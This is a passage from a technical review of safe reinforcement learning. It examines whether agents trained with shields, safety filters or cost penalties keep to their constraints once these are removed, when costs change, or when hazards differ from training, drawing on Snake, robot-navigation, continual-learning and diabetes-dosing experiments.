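With the shield off, the snake trained without one won most often. The penalties helped, but the better of the two penalized snakes still won 94 fewer games. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after training. They got a similar result with a more cautious snake that focused on apples. There, the snake trained with the strict shield and penalties had considerably fewer collisions than the others trained with a shield, but the snake trained without one was still clearly safer.

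Wins don't measure safety alone, because a snake can also lose when its rival eats faster. With the strict shield on, the trained snakes could lose only that way. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield, and the collision counts from those games show the same pattern. But the published figures don't show how much results varied across repeated training runs. Hamilton and colleagues' experience with random seeds suggests some caution about small differences, such as the one between the two penalized snakes.

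Könighofer and colleagues think the penalties worked poorly because they came too early. The shield penalizes a snake for entering a corridor where a collision might happen later. An unshielded snake loses when it crashes, and the link between the crash and the loss may be easier to learn.

The flat penalty may have been another problem. With the strict shield, choosing a corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision brings a penalty of 100, the same as a certain crash or losing the game. A snake that learned only from its losses would value that risk at about −2. The penalty gives the snake a strong signal about which actions the shield blocks but no information about how dangerous they are.

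### Switching the shield off gradually

Könighofer and colleagues kept the shield on throughout training and removed it at the end. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) removed it early and let the agent keep learning. They used six grid tasks in which the agent can't observe everything it needs to know, such as its exact position or the location of a patrolling robot. The shield works as an action mask.

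Carr and colleagues trained their agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-learning algorithms. They removed the shield from some agents after 1,000 episodes. For others, they gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. When that probability is 0.9, for example, one unsafe choice in ten goes ahead and the agent experiences the consequences.

The table counts violations, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode can have one at most.

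| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents weaned off the shield gradually had far fewer violations than agents that abruptly lost it. The latter had none in their first 1,000 episodes and 1,867 in the other 4,000, or nearly one for every two episodes. Carr and colleagues explain that an agent that abruptly loses the shield remembers some good decisions but has relied on the shield too much, and still has to learn which actions are unsafe. The agents weaned off gradually had learned most of that by the time the shield was gone.

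These results are less direct evidence of a persistent constraint than the spacecraft and Snake experiments, because the agents kept learning after the shield was turned off. The violations counted after learning therefore come from policies that had also trained without full protection. To measure what the agents had learned with the shield on, the experimenters would have had to freeze the policies at episode 1,000 and count violations with it off. The published totals don't separate the first unshielded episodes from the rest.

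The experiment does show that early shielding can help an agent become safe later, which seems to conflict with the Snake result. The reason may be that some tasks are harder to learn without help. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. An unshielded agent rarely reaches the exit, so it has few successes to learn from. The unshielded snake, by contrast, had plenty of apples and learned well from its losses.

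The shield's effect also varied across the six tasks, which an average over them would not show. In a task where the agent has to evade a faster robot, the shield often blocked nothing, and many of the actions it did block had only a small chance of causing a collision. Carr and colleagues found that the shield barely improved the agent's performance there.

### Training with a filter and a penalty together

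Yang and colleagues designed their method, CBF-RL, specifically so that the filter could come off. During training, it combines the filter with a penalty in the reward, based on what the policy proposed before the filter corrected it. The penalty has two parts. One is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the filter's limit on approach speed. The other depends on the distance between the proposed velocity and the corrected one:

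exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

This is 0 when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. Yang and colleagues add the two parts and multiply the sum by 100.

When a robot is half a metre from an obstacle, the filter allows an approach speed of 0.5 metres per second. With the paper's σ of 0.5, the penalty is about 14 for proposing 0.6 metres per second and about 198 for proposing 1.5. A step at full speed towards the goal earns a reward of 20, so the penalty is large enough to matter. Unlike the fixed penalty in Snake, it also shrinks as the proposal gets closer to the corrected velocity, so it reflects how far wrong the policy was.

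The test used a simulated robot that crosses a square area to reach a goal, with the obstacles, start and goal placed at random. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each policy reached the goal without hitting anything.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
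| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The first two methods look the same with the filter on. Only the test without it shows that one policy had learned to avoid obstacles and the other had relied mostly on the filter.

The filter-only policy did worse than even the policy trained with neither measure. The ordinary reward in this environment includes a small penalty for collisions. A robot trained without a filter hits obstacles and receives that penalty, so it learns something about avoiding them. The filter prevents these collisions, so the robot never receives the penalty and can't learn from it.

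Most of the combined method's success without a filter seems to come from the penalty. Penalty-only training reached 91.9 per cent, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance over 1,000 tests. The filter made training safer and faster. It also seems to have helped when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, typically up to about a fifth of its top speed. Without a filter, the combined policy then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of tests and the penalty-only policy in 87.6 per cent.

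Even the combined policy still depended on the filter to some extent. It failed in about 10 of 1,000 environments with the filter on and 73 with it off. By the working definition, the policy internalized most of the constraint, and the difference of 6.3 percentage points measures how much protection the filter still provided.

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran it without a filter in the real world. It steered around obstacles even when its operator's command would have sent it into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without their method stumbled. These demonstrations are encouraging because real sensors and motors differ from simulated ones, but Yang and colleagues report no success rates for them that could be compared with the 1,000 simulated tests.

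### The case for leaving the filter on

To engineers who intend to keep the filter on, the whole test can look artificial. Nobody judges a car's brakes by removing them.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the usual worry that a permanent filter limits an agent's performance. It shows that a perfect filter does not reduce a single agent's performance in the long run. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. Any safe policy therefore behaves the same with or without the filter, and the best safe policy is still available to the learner.

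*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the argument to contests between two robots. It proves that if both robots train behind perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own policy alone, the resulting behaviour is also an equilibrium among all safe policies. If one robot had a better safe policy, it could have used that policy behind its filter, since the filter wouldn't have changed it.

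The paper tested the idea with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with that filter on, and kept it on in matches. In simulation, this approach won more often than eight other safe reinforcement-learning methods. It also coped with a human opponent in tests on physical robots.

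Some of the earlier experiments support the advice to train and deploy with the same filter. With the strict shield on, the two penalized snakes won slightly more games than the snake trained without a shield. In an earlier experiment with a much simpler learner, the snake trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games and the one trained without it won 54. Both played those games with the shield on.

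The choice is especially clear in one set of Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking results, where the filter made the smallest correction needed to keep the spacecraft safe.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0.78 | 0.76 |

An engineer who is certain that the filter will always work should choose the first agent. An engineer who isn't should choose the second.

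Keeping the filter on permanently is therefore sound engineering, but the proofs that support it don't show that the policy has internalized the constraints, because they cover the policy and filter together. Behind a perfect filter, an unsafe proposal and its safe replacement lead to the same result, so a policy gains nothing by proposing safe actions itself. A policy could be optimal under these theorems and still propose driving into every hazard it meets. We therefore can't tell from a high score with the filter on whether the policy proposes safe actions by itself.

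The argument also requires designers to show that the filter is correct, fast and always available. The theorem assumes perfect filters and that both players keep to safe actions, but the filters in the touchdown game are learned approximations. Könighofer and colleagues warn that their shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so an agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished checking it. They recommend the shield only where the agent can wait. A filter's model may also not fit changed conditions, even when designers add the filter at test time to protect unseen patients.

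A faulty filter can also make a good policy fail. In 3D docking, one of Hamilton and colleagues' filters intervened at every step. Agents trained without this filter, but penalised for violations, docked in 80 per cent of episodes with it off and 3 per cent with it on.

An agent can keep its filter and still have a policy that is safe without it. Yang and colleagues' combined policy and filter-only policy both did best with their filters on, and were then almost equally successful. If the filter failed, the combined policy would still reach its goal in about nine environments out of ten, compared with about four for the filter-only policy.

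## Does an agent stay safe when the costs change?

If an agent keeps learning after its cost penalty is removed, it has no incentive to stay safe and can earn more reward by returning to its shortcuts. A search found no experiment that measured how quickly trained agents do this. Other changes to the costs are easier to make but less informative. Turning off the costs for a frozen policy changes only its score. A policy that observes its safety budget may react to a new budget, but its designers built it to do so.

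### Turning off the costs for a frozen policy

Safety Gym records costs in a dictionary called "info", which an ordinary policy never receives. Suppose a researcher freezes a Lagrangian policy, sets every cost in the dictionary to zero, and repeats an episode with the same layout and random seed. The robot makes exactly the same movements. If it spent 20 steps in hazards the first time, it does so again, but the recorded cost falls from 20 to 0. This test provides no evidence about how the policy learned to avoid hazards, because no ordinary policy could detect the change.

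Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 has no effect on a frozen policy. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) see this as a limitation of the usual design, because an agent's actions should intuitively depend on its safety constraint, but standard policies have no way to take it into account. A few experimental agents receive past costs as inputs and adapt to them without retraining.

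### Policies that observe their budget

Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's inputs. The budget, z, starts each episode at the cost limit. After every step, the software updates it:

z ← (z − c) / γ

Here c is the cost of the latest step and γ is a discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the update just subtracts c, so a robot that starts with 25 has 15 left after ten unsafe steps. The robot trains on its normal reward while z is zero or more. Once z falls below zero, the training code replaces that reward with a fixed penalty at every step. In theory, an infinite penalty would keep every episode within the budget, not just the average, but a working algorithm must use a large finite one.

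*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) explains why a robot might need this input. Two paths to a goal run through the same hazard and cross inside it. Suppose the first spends 20 steps in the hazard before the crossing and 5 after it, while the second spends 5 before and 20 after. Either path stays within a limit of 25 steps in the hazard. But a robot that arrives by the first and leaves by the second spends 40. At the crossing, the robot can't determine from its position alone which exits would keep it within the limit.

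The Sauté paper reports that a policy trained on one budget can generalize to others, and that sampling a random starting budget in each training episode can produce one policy for a set of budgets. Some of this generalization is unsurprising because, without discounting, a robot that trains with a budget of 25 also gets practice with 10 left as it uses up the budget. It would be less familiar with a starting budget of 50.

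To make training safer, the second paper's method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and gradually loosens it, because Sootla and colleagues had observed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost. Simmer can tighten the budget again if costs overshoot. It changes the budget during training, so it doesn't test how a trained agent behaves under a new one.

Other methods give the policy its limit directly. A Lagrangian agent, by contrast, has to train again for each new limit, as CRAX's agents apparently did. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains one policy for many limits, and claims that its method is the first successful one that learns through live interaction and adapts safely to limits it never trained on.

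The Constrained Decision Transformer does something similar with a fixed set of recorded data. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept the requested reward constant and varied the requested cost. The policy's actual cost followed the request closely and stayed below the limit. A simpler policy, which imitated the data and also received the limit as an input, adapted to some extent within the range of the data. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, that policy's actual cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell significantly on others. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to this kind of training, and its policy can still adapt to different limits.

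These results are useful to a designer whose safety requirement has changed, because the agent can follow the new requirement without more training. They are not evidence of an internalized constraint. In a 1,000-step episode with binary costs, a budget of 1,000 in effect removes the constraint, because the total cost cannot exceed it. A policy that follows its input faithfully would then ignore the hazards. Like the agents in the absent-supervisor task, it would be responding to a visible signal that unsafe behaviour carries no penalty.

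Breaking the counter would be a more revealing change. The designer would still want the robot to spend no more than 25 steps in hazards, but z would stay at 25 throughout the episode. The frozen policy would then act at every step as if the robot had not yet entered a hazard. A robot that had learned to stop after five shortcuts might keep taking them until the episode ended.

### Training on without the penalty

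An agent with two actions can illustrate what happens when learning continues. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while a detour earns a reward of 0.6 and incurs no cost. The limit on the average cost is 0.1.

If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and its average cost is p. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut 10 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.64. The multiplier λ that makes this policy optimal is 0.4. With that penalty, the shortcut yields 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as the detour. So even while the penalty is on, the agent has no preference for the safe action, because the penalty only cancels out the shortcut's advantage.

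Now set λ to 0 and let the agent keep learning. Suppose a single number x, called a logit, determines the policy, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gradient of the average reward with respect to x is:

0.4 × p × (1 − p)

If x follows this gradient exactly at a learning rate of 1, the agent changes as follows:

| Time since the penalty ended | Probability of the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
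| 0 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 17 | 20% | 0.68 |
| 33 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 80% | 0.92 |
| 66 | 90% | 0.96 |

The average reward rises all the way to p = 1, where the cost is ten times the old limit. So the gradient always points towards the shortcut, and no term in it reflects the agent's earlier training under a constraint.

The change starts slowly because the gradient contains p, so an agent that rarely takes the shortcut gets only small updates towards it. An agent that started at 1 per cent instead of 10 would need about 270 units of time to reach 50 per cent, roughly eight times as long. Both agents have the same objective, and the second is slower only because it seldom tries the action with the higher reward. An observer could mistake this delay for a stronger commitment to safety.

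Reducing the penalty has the same eventual result as removing it. At λ = 0.3, the shortcut still has an advantage of 0.1, and the agent reaches 50 per cent after about 133 units of time instead of 33. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared fixed penalty weights on a grid task, including 1, 0.001 and 0. Agents with a weight of 0.001 behaved much like agents with no penalty. Because the weights were fixed, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a penalty disappears partway through, but it does confirm that a penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for unsafe behaviour.

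A large network could lose its safe habits faster or slower than the agent in this example. The example's unit of time is arbitrary, it has one adjustable number, and its gradient is exact. A robot's policy has thousands of weights that affect many situations at once, and it learns from noisy samples. The drift also depends on a conflict between reward and safety. If the detour also earned 1, the gradient would be zero and the agent would keep taking the shortcut 10 per cent of the time.

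### Evidence from agents that keep learning

Two searches of arXiv preprints found no experiment that trained an agent under a cost limit and then continued training it on reward alone. One search was for work on fine-tuning a constrained policy with reward only, and the other was for work on continual reinforcement learning in which agents forget safety constraints. Such an experiment may still exist, perhaps under a different description.

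In continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns a series of tasks. One of the main problems is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes the agent worse at an old one. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents forget constraints in the same way.

In one of their environments, a robotic arm learns to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, and then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. This cost is calculated the same way in every task, although the reward changes.

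CPO's costs jumped when the arm moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it later returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO loses its learned ability to satisfy its constraint when the reward signal changes. That would be a serious weakness, since training still included the cost and the mug was still just as fragile.

Besides forgetting, lack of skill could explain a spike in cost. Reaching for a button requires different movements, and an arm that hasn't practised them may knock the mug over. A handful of accidents could be enough to cause the spike, because one knock at the start of a 500-step episode adds almost 45,000 to the cost unless the arm stands the mug up again.

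Safe EWC, one of Coursey and colleagues' methods, avoided the spikes, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. The low completion rate may partly explain why it avoided them, because an arm that hardly learns to push buttons has fewer chances to hit the mug.

In the other two environments, reward and safety conflict more directly. A simulated half-cheetah and a four-legged ant earn reward for running but incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. Every million steps, they lose legs or get them back. The table shows the average total cost for each task, divided by the number of times the agent trained on it.

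| Algorithm | Role of the cost in training | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 7,368 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | None | 6,423 | 11,062 |
| CF-EWC | Decides which behaviour to preserve | 6,294 | 11,209 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable penalty | 831 | 1,010 |
| CPO | Constrained update | 496 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | Fixed penalty | 393 | 312 |

Agents trained on reward alone incurred about 8 to 36 times as much cost as those trained with a penalty or constrained update. This gives an idea of how agents behave when nothing counteracts the reward. But the agents in the first three rows never trained under a penalty, so they had no cautious habits to lose.

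Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard way to reduce forgetting. After each task, it estimates how important each weight in the network was, then penalizes changes to the important ones. Such a penalty on weight changes could in principle preserve a safe habit after the cost is removed. In the two-action example, adding one with a strength of 1 would make the shortcut's probability level off at about 17 per cent, and a strength of 10 would hold it to just over 10 per cent. But the penalty preserves old behaviour of every kind, and it is part of the training code. If an agent stayed safe with this penalty in place, the experimenter would have to remove it as well as the cost to find out whether the policy was keeping to the constraint by itself.

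CF-EWC tries to preserve safe behaviour selectively. When it estimates which weights matter, it counts a step with a cost of 1 half as much as a step with no cost. This barely changed the half-cheetah's cost, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget its unsafe behaviour is not enough to make it safe. However, these agents had little safe behaviour to preserve, since nothing in training had given them a reason to slow down. The researchers didn't test CF-EWC on an agent that had first learned to respect the speed limit.

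One of Coursey and colleagues' side experiments comes close to removing the cost by accident. When they moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward into the training loss, which the learning algorithm minimizes, the half-cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But the reward, forgetting and cost figures are all identical to those for PPO with EWC, which had no penalty. More likely, the recorded cost was already a constant when the code calculated the loss, so adding it didn't affect the gradient. If so, these agents trained without any cost from the start.

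An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), gives some evidence that safe behaviour can carry over between tasks while a penalty remains. Safe EWC at first broke the intact half-cheetah's speed limit more than CPO did, but by the fourth time the half-cheetah was intact, Safe EWC broke the limit less than CPO. Results for the damaged robots are harder to interpret, because a robot that runs badly has fewer opportunities to speed.

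Agents can also lose safe habits when neither the task nor the enforcement changes. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that learned the video game Pong while an overseer blocked its catastrophic actions. The agent kept attempting them, and even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing one varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The rate of attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which they took as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. An experiment that removes the cost would therefore need a comparison group that keeps training with the cost on. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell how much of any rise in violations came from removing the cost and how much from forgetting.

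### Taking a safety critic to a new task

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) carried the enforcement over to the new task. Their agent first practises on an easier task where failures are tolerable. There it trains both a policy and a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure such as a fall.

The agent then learns a harder task while the critic masks risky actions. The software samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The policy's objective also still includes a Lagrangian penalty on the estimated risk.

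In one test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with a critic practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to move at 0.4. While learning the faster speed, it fell about 5 per cent of the time, about a third as often as a robot trained without a critic. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent with the critic failed 1 per cent of the time. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the agent without a critic did better at the task itself.

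These experiments show that an agent can learn about danger on one task and use that knowledge on another. They don't show that the policy would stay safe by itself, because the mask and the penalty were both active throughout the second task. The agent without a critic doesn't test this either, because it had also practised without one. Srinivasan and colleagues gave one rival method the same pretrained policy as their own, but that method still penalized the policy using the critic's estimates. The missing test would start from the pretrained policy, remove the mask and every safety penalty, and count falls as the agent learned to go faster.

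### Do constraints transfer better than rewards?

Ray and colleagues conjectured that separating constraints from rewards would make safety requirements easier to learn and transfer between tasks, and that agents would meet them more robustly. For example, a cost function that penalizes striking a human applies whatever product a robot is assembling, while a reward function for assembling one product may be useless for another.

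The argument for transfer applies to cost functions, which an engineer can reuse to train the next agent. It doesn't imply that a trained policy will keep to the constraint on a new task once the cost function is removed. The safety critic partly supports the conjecture, because a learned measure of risk made a second task safer. But a critic transfers less easily than a rule against striking humans, because it predicts failures for a particular policy under particular physical conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also assumes that the practice task covered the situations that arise later.

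Research on learning from demonstrations also gives the conjecture some support. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers the reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Some methods also infer constraints, or infer them instead. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned to keep its distance from a wall and then followed a new wall without colliding. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the method accounts for safety explicitly. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that its method of inferring constraints guarantees safety, which inverse reinforcement learning cannot do.

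Inferring constraints complicates the learning problem, though. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a reward function could represent the same information more simply. It finds a trade-off between reducing that complexity and generalizing to new environments, so the case for separate constraints depends partly on how much the environment will change.

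All of this work transfers a constraint or a measure of risk, which something still has to apply to the agent. In the coffee-mug experiment, the cost function transferred perfectly because it was the same on every task, but CPO's violations still jumped when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task.

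## Does an agent stay safe when the hazards differ from those in training?

In the most direct published test, agents usually did not stay safe. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms to manage simulated patients with diabetes. Seven averaged within the safety limits on the patients used in training, but outside those limits on new patients.

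An agent may commit more safety violations under new hazards because it lacks the skill to behave safely in unfamiliar conditions, or because it never learned the right constraint. A test can distinguish these explanations only if the experimenter chooses the change in hazards carefully.

### Three kinds of change

The mildest change is a new layout from the same distribution, which Safety Gym provides in every episode.

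A larger change alters positions or dynamics. Familiar hazards may appear where training rarely or never put them, as in the lava task with the moved bridge, or the same action may have a different effect, as when safe-control-gym changes the mass of a cart's pole. Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's tools so that researchers could build environments with new layout distributions and new combinations of constraints. The problem was already known by then, and they cite a 2019 paper by Kenton and colleagues that used ensembles (groups of networks) to help learned safety-critical behaviour generalize.

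The third change introduces a new kind of hazard. A robot trained among hazard circles might come across a hole in the floor. To avoid it, the robot's policy would have to treat holes as dangerous even though they had never incurred a cost in training.

### Why Safety Gym can't easily pose a new kind of hazard

Each of Safety Gym's simulated lidar sensors detects only one kind of object, whereas a real lidar measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam. The robot therefore never has to work out whether an object is a vase or a pillar, only how to respond to each sensor's readings.

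Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot that trained among hazard circles will avoid pillars. There are three ways to set up the test, and none of them works well:

- The robot has no pillar sensor. It can't detect the pillars, so hitting one says nothing about what it learned.
- The robot has a pillar sensor but trained without pillars. The sensor read zero throughout training. In a standard network, the update to a weight on an input is proportional to the value of that input, so these weights stay at their random starting values. When a pillar appears, the robot might swerve, speed up or do nothing.
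- The researcher sends pillar readings through the hazard sensor. The robot will probably avoid the pillars, but only because its inputs no longer distinguish them from hazard circles.

Safety-Gymnasium and HASARD both have environments that use camera images, which would remove the ready-made categories. A robot with a camera might avoid a hole because it looks like a hazard circle. But if the hole doesn't resemble any hazard from training, driving into it breaks no rule the robot has learned, as with HASARD's acid pits.

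### Lost skill or lost constraint

The robot that steers away from any hazard it senses and the robot that only stays near the walls have equal costs when all the hazards are near the middle of the floor.

An experimenter now makes the floor slippery. The first robot still steers away from hazards but sometimes slides into them, so its cost rises. The second robot hugs the wall, far from any hazard, so its cost hardly changes. It looks safer on this test, although it never learned to avoid hazards.

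Moving some of the hazards to the walls gives the opposite result. The first robot steers around them. The second learned the wrong rule, so it drives through them, though it still reaches its goals as efficiently as before.

Langosco and colleagues study a similar failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable under a distribution shift but pursues the wrong target. The wall-hugging robot shows the equivalent failure for a constraint. During training, the rules "stay near the walls" and "stay out of hazards" led to the same behaviour, and the difference became visible only when the experimenter broke the correlation between them. A diagnostic shift breaks such a correlation while leaving the agent able to do the task safely.

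The main sign that an agent has lost a constraint is a rise in cost while return holds steady. If return collapses too, lost skill is a likely explanation. Rising cost with steady return isn't conclusive, because the agent might detect its goal but fail to detect a hazard.

### New obstacles on a learned path

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes an agent that couldn't detect the change in hazards. The experiments used small grids based on AI Safety Gridworlds, where the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 50 for a collision and 1 for each step. After the agent had trained on a single layout for up to 2,000 episodes, Jin and colleagues placed obstacles in four cells across its best route.

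Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and collided with an obstacle. It observes only its own coordinates, so it had no information about the new obstacles. In the cell before the obstacle, it received the same observation as in training and made the same move. The collision is therefore not evidence that the agent had lost a skill or a constraint.

The shields did have that information, since they checked each move against the changed grid. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent stuck in front of the obstacles. Jin and colleagues' own shield checks further ahead, testing whether the agent's intended moves would become unsafe within a set number of steps. If they would, it makes a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates for nearby cells, simulates moves from those cells, corrects the unsafe ones, updates the copy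 and picks an action from it.

The agent went round in a loop with a horizon of zero steps, but found a safe route to the goal with a horizon of one. Averaged over several starting cells, its routes with the one-step horizon took about 6 per cent more steps than the best possible ones. Retraining produced the best routes, but the agent had to learn in the new grid first.

In a second grid, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third time step. The unshielded agent ran into it. With the simple shield, the agent waited at the gate and then took the shortest route, while a retrained agent took a 13-step detour. Jin and colleagues note that the detour would have been the better choice if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later.

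### One patient in training, nine in testing

The diabetes testbed changes the dynamics but keeps the same definition of danger. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or both to keep the patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it high.

Kwon and colleagues simulated ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults with each of three forms of diabetes: type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. They trained eight algorithms separately on each of these nine groups, giving 72 combinations of algorithm and group. Training used only the first patient in each group and episodes of one simulated day. They then froze the policies and tested them on the group's other nine patients for seven simulated days.

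They report time in range, which is the percentage of time that glucose stays within the target limits, and a risk index that weights low and high glucose differently. Their example safety constraints are a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
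|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patient and neither on the new ones. PCPO, which projects each update back towards the constraint, never met the limits, even on the training patient. Kwon and colleagues report that time in range fell by more than 10 per cent. That holds for five of the seven, while RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian lost 8 to 9 percentage points.

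A likely cause is that the policy can't observe how strongly a patient responds to insulin. Suppose the training patient's glucose is 170 and the policy recommends two units. If each unit lowers glucose by 30, the dose brings it down to 110. A new patient with the same observations would get the same dose, but if that patient is twice as sensitive to insulin, their glucose would fall to 50, which is severely low.

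This looks more like lost skill than a lost constraint, but the testbed can't confirm it because its task and its constraint are almost the same. Most of the reward comes from lowering the patient's predicted clinical risk over the next two hours, and the cost is based on the same risk function. A policy that doses badly therefore tends to do worse on both. Because an agent can hardly do well at the task while ignoring the constraint, the testbed is unlikely to reveal an agent that ignores it.

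In every test, the simulator also rejected insulin when the glucose reading was below 70, made the agent wait an hour between doses, and allowed at most eight doses a day. Scores described as unshielded therefore include some protection from outside the policy, and the policies' own recommendations may have been less safe than the table suggests.

The experiment is still strong evidence that meeting a constraint in training doesn't guarantee meeting it under new dynamics. A hospital would care that the agent violated the limits on new patients, whatever the reason.

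### Checking each dose at test time

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the frozen policies. The shield predicts the patient's glucose for every combination of the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose and the available meal sizes. Its prediction model combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent data, so the shield can adapt to a new patient while the policy's weights stay fixed.

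If the model predicts that an action will make glucose fall below 80 or rise too high, the shield makes that action less likely. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends fast carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, it leaves decisions to the policy, because small errors in that range made the shield overreact.

The table shows time in range with the shield on, followed by the change from the unshielded policy in percentage points.

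| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| FOCOPS | 82.6% (+3.1) | 76.7% (+3.5) | 79.7% (+5.4) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.8) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| RCPO | 86.5% (+6.9) | 84.3% (+12.7) | 80.3% (+0.9) |
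| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO gained 13 to 14 per cent only in type 2 diabetes with a pump, and much less in the other two conditions, though the paper's abstract gives those figures for all the conditions. Kwon and colleagues also give an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but the eight gains in the table average 4.5.

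Subtracting the gains from the shielded results shows that only two of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both limits without the shield, both of them using CPO. Adding the shield raised that number to 14. The other ten still failed, three of them because PCPO had learned so little. The shield can only choose among actions to which the policy already assigns a high probability, so it can't do much for a poor policy.

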